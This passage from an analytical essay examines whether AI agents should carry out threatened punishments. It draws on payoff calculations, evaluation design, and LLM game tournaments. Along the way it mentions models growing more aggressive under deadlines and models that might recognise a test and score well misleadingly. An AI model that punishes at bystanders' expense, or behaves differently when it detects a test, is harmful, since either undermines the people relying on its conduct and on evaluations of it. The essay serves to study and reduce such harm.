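| Single encounter, attack over | Holds back | Punishes | Holds back | Holds back |
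| More challengers are coming, and punishing now would pay | Punishes | Punishes | Holds back | Holds back |
| Attack still under way, and the agent can block it | Blocks it | Blocks it | Blocks it | Does nothing |

Only a refusing agent holds back in the first two situations and acts in the third. The third would identify a model like Qwen3-8B, which may appear restrained because it doesn't respond to the situation. Researchers should also run the game without an opening threat, because people who have made a threat are more likely to punish others at a loss to themselves, and a model may have learned the same tendency.

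The test would have to include the likely causes of failure. The owner could order the agent to punish, offer it another agent to do the work, or suggest describing the punishment as defence. The test would also need deadlines, because GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive under them. It would even have to vary details that shouldn't matter. Reversing the order in which two actions appeared lowered cooperation by 58 percentage points in one of Bin Tareaf's models, and asking another to reason step by step lowered it by 99. The description of restraint may matter as well. Payne's models never chose any of the eight options that conceded something, even when they were losing, so a model might punish only because the prompt makes restraint sound like surrender.

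A developer needs far more trials than the few dozen that can satisfy a challenger. If an agent punishes after 1% of failed threats, 1,000 failed threats still lead to ten punishments, and bystanders lose 1,000 units. To be 95% confident that the rate is below 1%, the developer needs 299 independent trials without a single punishment. For a rate below 0.1%, it needs 2,995.

The developer would need 299 different scenarios, rather than one repeated 299 times, because a model may handle one scenario well and fail in another. Testing each scenario with every combination of two orders of options, three kinds of instruction from the owner, with and without a deadline, and with and without step-by-step reasoning would take 7,176 runs, far fewer than the 380,000 responses in the nuclear benchmark.

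A good score could still mislead if the model recognises the test. Bin Tareaf asked models separately whether they could name the game they were playing, and changed the payoffs so that the familiar human result was no longer the profitable one. A test of refusal could use both methods and place the decision inside ordinary work, such as managing a company's network during a dispute. The developer would have to repeat the test after each retraining and whenever the agent gained a new tool, since the tool may give it a means of punishment that earlier tests did not cover.

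## Whether fewer executed threats outweigh more exploitation

Weighing the extra attacks on agents that refuse against the harm done by agents that carry out threats requires estimating how often threats fail and how much damage the punishment does, and deciding whose losses count.

### The break-even point

Suppose challengers can recognise a refusing agent and attack it at every opportunity, while only a share e of them attack a punishing agent. Each unpunished attack costs 10, and each failed threat costs the defender and bystanders 112 between them. As in the earlier comparison, refusal does less damage overall when

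112e > 10, or e > 8.9%

So punishing does less damage than refusing only if the threat stops at least 91% of attacks. An owner who counts only their own losses prefers a punishing agent until e reaches 83%.

The break-even point changes most with the harm to bystanders:

| Bystanders' loss from one punishment | Refusal is better once e exceeds | Share of attacks the threat must stop |
|---|---|---|
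| 0 | 83% | 17% |
| 10 | 45% | 55% |
| 100 | 8.9% | 91% |
| 1,000 | 1% | 99% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 99.9% |

People who agree about how well threats work can therefore disagree about refusal because they have different punishments in mind. Weak evidence that a fine deters is enough to defend it, but defending a punishment that costs bystanders 10,000 requires showing that the threat fails less than once in 1,000 encounters. Being 95% confident of that would take about 3,000 encounters without a failure, and few defenders will ever have such a record.

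A threat can deter most challengers and still do more damage than refusing to punish. In the earlier group of challengers, gains from an unpunished attack are spread evenly from 0 to 20. If they put the chance of punishment at 30%, about 86% of them don't attack. Because the other 14% do, an agent that always punishes causes an average loss of 16 per challenger, compared with 10 for a refusing agent, which all of them attack. To do better than the refusing agent, the punishing agent has to raise their estimate above 31%, which is close to the one third that deters everyone.

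### Changing the assumptions

These totals leave out false alarms, in which a punishing agent strikes someone who did not attack. In each one, the agent loses 2, the innocent party loses 40 and bystanders lose 100. If false alarms occur in 1% of encounters, the break-even point falls from 8.9% to 7.7%. If they occur in more than 7%, refusal is better even if the threat never fails.

False alarms matter most where attacks are rare. In 1,000 crises, the defender described earlier suffered one real attack. It punished the attacker and about five parties that had done nothing, which brings the total loss to 822. A refusing agent would match that loss only if it suffered more than 82 attacks in the same 1,000 crises. Whether refusal would increase attacks that much depends on how many of the other 999 parties ever wanted to attack.

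Attacks may also increase as challengers learn that they succeed. Suppose a refusing agent suffers one attack in its first year, and the number doubles each year. After four years it has suffered 15 attacks and lost 150. If a punishing agent meets one challenger a year over the same period, its expected total is 448e, so refusal is better only if e exceeds 33%. Hammond and colleagues warn that others can adapt to an inflexible cooperative commitment and exploit it. They give the example of Red Lobster, a restaurant chain whose offer of unlimited shrimp some people blamed for its bankruptcy. A refusal designed to survive pressure from owners is harder for a developer to withdraw than that offer was for the chain, though owners can respond to early attacks by improving their defences.

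The attack itself may also hurt outsiders, perhaps by much more than the earlier loss of 10. A ransomware attack on a hospital harms patients, and money from one successful extortion can pay for the next. If every attack did 100 in harm to bystanders, as much as the punishment does, a refusing agent's total would be 110 per attack and a punishing agent's would be 212e, which puts the break-even point at 52%.

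How to count the challenger's gains and losses is partly a moral question. If we count its loss of 40 when the agent punishes but ignore its gain of 5 when the agent does not, the break-even point is 6.6%. Counting the gain as well gives the earlier limit of about 3%, but many people would object to treating what an attacker takes as a benefit. The objection to counting losses is weaker because, when punishment is countervalue, much of the loss falls on a population that may have had no say in the attack.

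| Assumption changed | Refusal is better once e exceeds |
|---|---|
| None | 8.9% |
| False alarms in 1% of encounters | 7.7% |
| Attacks on the refusing agent double each year for four years | 33% |
| Each attack also costs bystanders 100 | 52% |
| The challenger's losses count | 6.6% |
| The challenger's losses and gains count | 3.3% |

All these figures rest on the assumption that the refusing agent is an easy target. If allies, defences or doubt about whether it would carry out its threats kept half of the challengers away, but gave a punishing agent no extra protection, the 8.9% would fall to about 4.5%.

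### Who pays and who gains

When e is between 8.9% and 83%, the owner and everyone else want different agents. At 30%, for example, an owner with a punishing agent expects to lose 3.6 from each challenger, and bystanders expect to lose 30. With a refusing agent, the owner loses 10 and bystanders lose nothing. Refusal reduces the total loss by 23.6 but increases the owner's loss by 6.4.

Economists call a loss that falls on outsiders an external cost, and they expect people to cause too much of it. Bystanders in this example would gain from paying the owner 7 to switch to a refusing agent, but they are scattered, and most don't know they are at risk until the punishment arrives. Hammond and colleagues say more generally that an agent can use commitments to shift risks or costs to others and so behave irresponsibly.

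Competition between owners makes this worse. In *An Economy of AI Agents*, Hadfield and Koh (2025) describe a two-stage game in which people choose their AI agents' preferences and the agents then bargain with each other. Economists have long known that you can benefit from sending a negotiator who is less desperate for agreement than you are. Employers have limited control over a human negotiator's preferences, but a designer may be able to choose an AI agent's preferences quite freely. Hadfield and Koh warn that this could lead to a "race to the bottom" that destroys much of what the agents are bargaining over.

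A developer that sells agents to owners will face the same pressure. Customers who compare two products will notice that one gives in to attackers, while most of the people it spares are not the developer's customers. So developers may offer too few refusing agents even where refusal is best for everyone taken together. A very large developer has somewhat more reason to offer them. If a quarter of the bystanders in the example were its customers, refusal would save those customers 7.5, more than the 6.4 the owner would lose. But they would probably never learn that they had been spared, so the developer might earn nothing from it.

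Liability could bring the owner's interests closer to everyone else's. At a failure rate of 30%, an owner who had to compensate bystanders for just over a fifth of their losses would prefer a refusing agent. At a failure rate of 10%, the owner would have to cover 88% of those losses. But courts can't collect more than an owner has. If the owner could pay bystanders at most 5, a failed threat would never cost the owner more than 17, and they would prefer a punishing agent until e reached 59%, however much damage the punishment did. Liability is therefore weakest for the most destructive punishments, where the case for refusal is strongest. A rule that requires refusal doesn't depend on the owner's wealth, but someone has to enforce it before the damage occurs.

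### Refusing agents sheltered by punishing ones

Most challengers will meet a mixture of refusing and punishing agents. While they cannot tell the two apart, refusing agents share the protection that punishing agents provide. Suppose that 1% of challengers attack whatever they believe and the rest attack only if they put the chance of punishment below 11%. For 1,000 encounters, the results are:

| Share of agents that refuse | Attacks | Punishments | Total loss of defenders and bystanders |
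|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | 10 | 1,120 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 | 610 |
| 80% | 10 | 2 | 304 |
| 90% | 1,000 | 100 | 20,200 |
| 100% | 1,000 | 0 | 10,000 |

Adding refusing agents reduces the damage without attracting more attacks, as long as they make up no more than 89% of the population. A population in which 80% refuse does about a quarter of the damage of one in which every agent punishes. Above 89%, challengers attack everyone, and the remaining punishing agents retaliate. If challengers' gains varied, attacks would increase gradually, but a mostly refusing population could still do more damage than a fully refusing one.

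Nothing keeps the population at 80%. Hadfield and Koh point to a 2007 analysis by the economists Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya of which preferences evolution would favour. In their model, pairs of individuals meet at random and act on their preferences, but material payoffs determine which preferences spread. If opponents can see a preference, it can spread by changing how they behave. For example, a visible taste for revenge might frighten attackers away. Hidden preferences cannot influence opponents in this way, so selection favours individuals who simply pursue their own material payoff.

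In the threat game, this favours hidden refusing agents, whose payoff is 2 higher than that of punishing agents whenever someone attacks. If attacks occur in 1% of encounters, the average advantage is only 0.02 per encounter, but it always favours refusing. Owners who respond to it will gradually replace their punishing agents, and the refusing share can pass 89%, the point at which deterrence collapses, without any single owner having caused it. Even then, no owner gains by being the only one to switch back.

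When challengers can tell the agents apart, the advantage shifts to punishing agents, which lose 0.12 per encounter while refusing agents lose 10. If refusing agents start at half the population and a fifth of their owners give up on them each year, their share falls to about 16% after five years. The remaining owners might be those with good defences or those who refuse on principle. As refusing agents became rare, challengers would have less reason to test for them, and might again be unable to tell them from punishing ones.

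Hammond and colleagues expect this kind of selection among AI agents, because developers and users discard models that perform badly, and software can change much faster than a species. They suggest giving agents unique identifiers so that other agents can track their reputations. That would help cooperative agents find each other, but it would also let every challenger look up whether an agent has refused to carry out its threats.

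### Cooperative models in hostile tournaments

Researchers have studied a related question by having language models compete in the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. When the same players meet repeatedly, either can punish a defection by defecting in a later round.

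Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, ran seven tournaments of this kind. Most began with 24 agents, two copies each of ten standard strategies and two language models. Every agent played every other. Strategies that scored above average could then gain copies at the expense of weaker ones, and the tournament ended after five such phases. The researchers varied the chance that a match would stop after each round, which determines how much time a player has to answer a defection. The results for the more advanced models were as follows:

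| Chance that a match stops after each round | GPT-4o-mini cooperated | GPT-4o-mini's final copies | Gemini 2.5 Flash cooperated | Gemini 2.5 Flash's final copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88% | 3 | 85% | 2 |
| 25% | 87% | 2 | 77% | 2 |
| 75% | 96% | 0 | 2% | 16 |

In the harshest tournament, GPT-4o-mini never defected first, and it had died out by the third phase. Gemini defected almost every time and took over two thirds of the population. This is the clearest experimental evidence that a model known for cooperating can do very badly against opponents that exploit it.

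But an unwillingness to punish did not eliminate GPT-4o-mini. Matches in that tournament lasted only 1.3 rounds on average, so there was rarely a second round in which to punish anyone. Tit for Tat, which copies its opponent's last move, also died out by the third phase, and the unforgiving Grim Trigger died out by the fourth. The only other survivor was a version of Tit for Tat that defects on its first move. To survive, agents had to avoid being exploited in the first place, which corresponds to defence in the threat game.

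Punishment had more chance to work in longer matches, but its harshest form, Grim Trigger, was not reliably the best. It grew from two copies to five in a long-match tournament with older language models, but stayed at two when better models replaced them. In another tournament, the researchers kept reintroducing an agent that moved at random. Generous Tit for Tat, which forgives one defection in ten, doubled its numbers, while Grim Trigger again stayed at two.

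In a final tournament, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini and Claude 3 Haiku played alongside a random agent and a program that tries to infer its opponent's strategy. After being exploited, Claude cooperated again 63% of the time, compared with 47% for GPT-4o-mini and 9% for Gemini. The three models started with four copies each. Gemini finished with six, Claude with five and GPT-4o-mini with three, so the more forgiving model did not always end up with fewer copies.

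Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and their selection method turns small differences in score into large differences in numbers. In the 75% tournament, the two models' average scores per move were 2.21 and 2.17. For this question, the most important difference between their game and the threat game is that punishing harms no bystanders and often benefits the punisher immediately, since a player who defects against a defector gets 1 instead of 0. A refusing agent could play that way too, because withholding cooperation is an ordinary sanction.

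Cooperation did better with newer models. Zúñiga Bolívar (2026), in *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, asked four of them, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 Mini, to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for 1,000-round matches, using three styles of prompt with each model. In each simulated population of 12 agents, successful types replaced others until one type remained. When the types started in equal numbers, the cooperative type won most often in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and prompt. The neutral type narrowly won the other two.

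He then started with eight aggressive agents out of 12, so chance alone would give the aggressive type 67% of the victories. It won 12% to 65% of the time, depending on the model and prompt. When he also reversed 10% of moves at random, the range rose to 52% to 77%. Hostile neighbours did more damage when combined with frequent mistakes, which make a friendly agent look hostile and set off retaliation.

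The cooperative strategies did not let others exploit them. With the plainest prompt and no random errors, those written by GPT-5.4 Mini always cooperated with each other but cooperated in under 3% of rounds against aggressive strategies. They survived by withdrawing cooperation from aggressors, without destroying anything. The simulations provide little evidence about disputes in which an attacker can take what it wants and leave, since a strategy has 1,000 rounds to respond. Zúñiga Bolívar also tested only one set of strategies per model, and each model translated its own strategies into code, so differences between models may partly reflect programming skill.

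The model, as well as the game, may affect which dispositions spread. In an experiment by Vallinder and Hughes that Hammond and colleagues describe, agents gave resources to one another over several generations, and the most successful half advised their successors. Cooperation increased among agents based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and declined among those based on GPT-4o. *LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (2026) cautions that selection may not have caused these changes, since a model may drift in one direction whenever it writes a new strategy.

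### Refusing together

An owner who refuses alone bears the exposure alone. If both sides refuse, each also gains something, because it no longer risks punishment itself. Suppose two companies' agents each have one opportunity to attack the other, with the payoffs of the running example. Each agent always attacks an opponent it knows will refuse, and attacks one it knows will punish 20% of the time, by misjudgement. One company's expected result is:

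| | Other agent refuses | Other agent punishes |
|---|---|---|
| Company's agent refuses | −5 | −18 |
| Company's agent punishes | +2.6 | −10.4 |

If both companies refuse, each gains 5 from its own attack and loses 10 from the other's. If both punish, each loses 12 as a defender and 40 as a challenger in a fifth of cases. This makes the choice between the two designs a Prisoner's Dilemma, because both companies are better off if both refuse, yet each does better by punishing, whatever the other does.

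Joint refusal also lowers the rate of failed threats above which owners prefer refusal. An owner acting alone prefers a refusing agent only if threats fail more than 83% of the time. In this example, both companies prefer joint refusal once threats fail more than 9.6% of the time, because each counts the punishments it would suffer as well as those it would inflict. This threshold is close to the 8.9% found by adding bystanders' losses to the defender's, even though the companies give no weight to bystanders' losses.

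An agent that refuses to carry out threats only against opponents that also refuse would remove the temptation to cheat. Two such agents would each end at −5, and one that met a punishing agent would punish too, ending at −10.4 instead of −18. Programs that read each other can in theory support this arrangement. *Formalization, Transparency, and Collusion in Open-Source Game Theory* (2026) applies the idea to model weights, company bylaws and constitutions as well as code. Including bylaws would help where an owner might retaliate after the agent had refused. But the standard theory assumes that each side receives an exact copy of whatever governs the other, and Hammond and colleagues note that this kind of transparency has no practical uses yet.

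Conditional refusers lose much more when they misread each other. If each agent's test of the other is right 90% of the time and errors are independent, two conditional refusers recognise each other 81% of the time. In 18% of meetings, one wrongly takes the other for a punisher and prepares to punish. The other believes it is safe, attacks and suffers the punishment, ending at −42 on average. Across all meetings, each agent loses about 8.9, not much less than the 10.4 it would lose if both simply punished. With 99% accuracy, the loss falls to 5.4.

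A punishing agent that is mistaken for a refuser does the same damage. With 90% accurate verification, conditional refusal is therefore worthwhile for a self-interested owner only if at least about two thirds of the other agents encountered are also conditional refusers. At 99% accuracy, 6% would be enough. Better verification could let a small group of developers start without waiting for the rest of the industry.

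Conditional refusers would also want to avoid revealing their disposition to everyone else. *Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) cites work by DiGiovanni and Clifton on agents that disclose private information only under certain conditions. Such disclosure can support efficient agreements. A conditional refuser might prove its disposition only to an agent that offered the same proof in return. The paper also cites research on agents that simulate each other before acting. Simulation can restore cooperation when distrust is the only obstacle, but it can also make new threats possible.

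Cooperative agents don't always prosper, even when agents can read each other's programs. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (2025), agents based on Kimi-K2 wrote programs that could read their opponents' programs. The researchers started with equal numbers of cooperative, deceptive and purely payoff-maximising agents and simulated which would spread. Cooperative agents did well in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, but payoff-maximisers dominated the Coin Game, which requires reasoning about space and time. The researchers suggest that cooperation is easy to write as a short program in the Prisoner's Dilemma and much harder in the Coin Game. Real disputes between companies are probably more like the Coin Game.

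An aggressor can also exploit the condition. A challenger that expects nobody to attack it gives up nothing by refusing to carry out threats. It could verifiably commit to refusing, which would oblige its target to refuse as well, and then attack without fear of punishment. Conditional refusal therefore works better between parties that can threaten each other than for a defender facing a thief. An agreement could close this gap by also banning attacks and enforcing the ban with ordinary sanctions. If each attack by the two companies led to a guaranteed penalty that left the attacker 6 worse off, neither would gain by attacking, and both would end at 0 instead of −5.

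Conditional refusal helps bystanders less than unconditional refusal, because a conditional refuser still carries out its threats against everyone outside the arrangement. If half of all agents were conditional refusers, agents met at random and verification was perfect, only a quarter of meetings would be free of the risk of punishment. If the same agents refused unconditionally, that quarter would still be free of the risk, and in another half of meetings only one side would punish.
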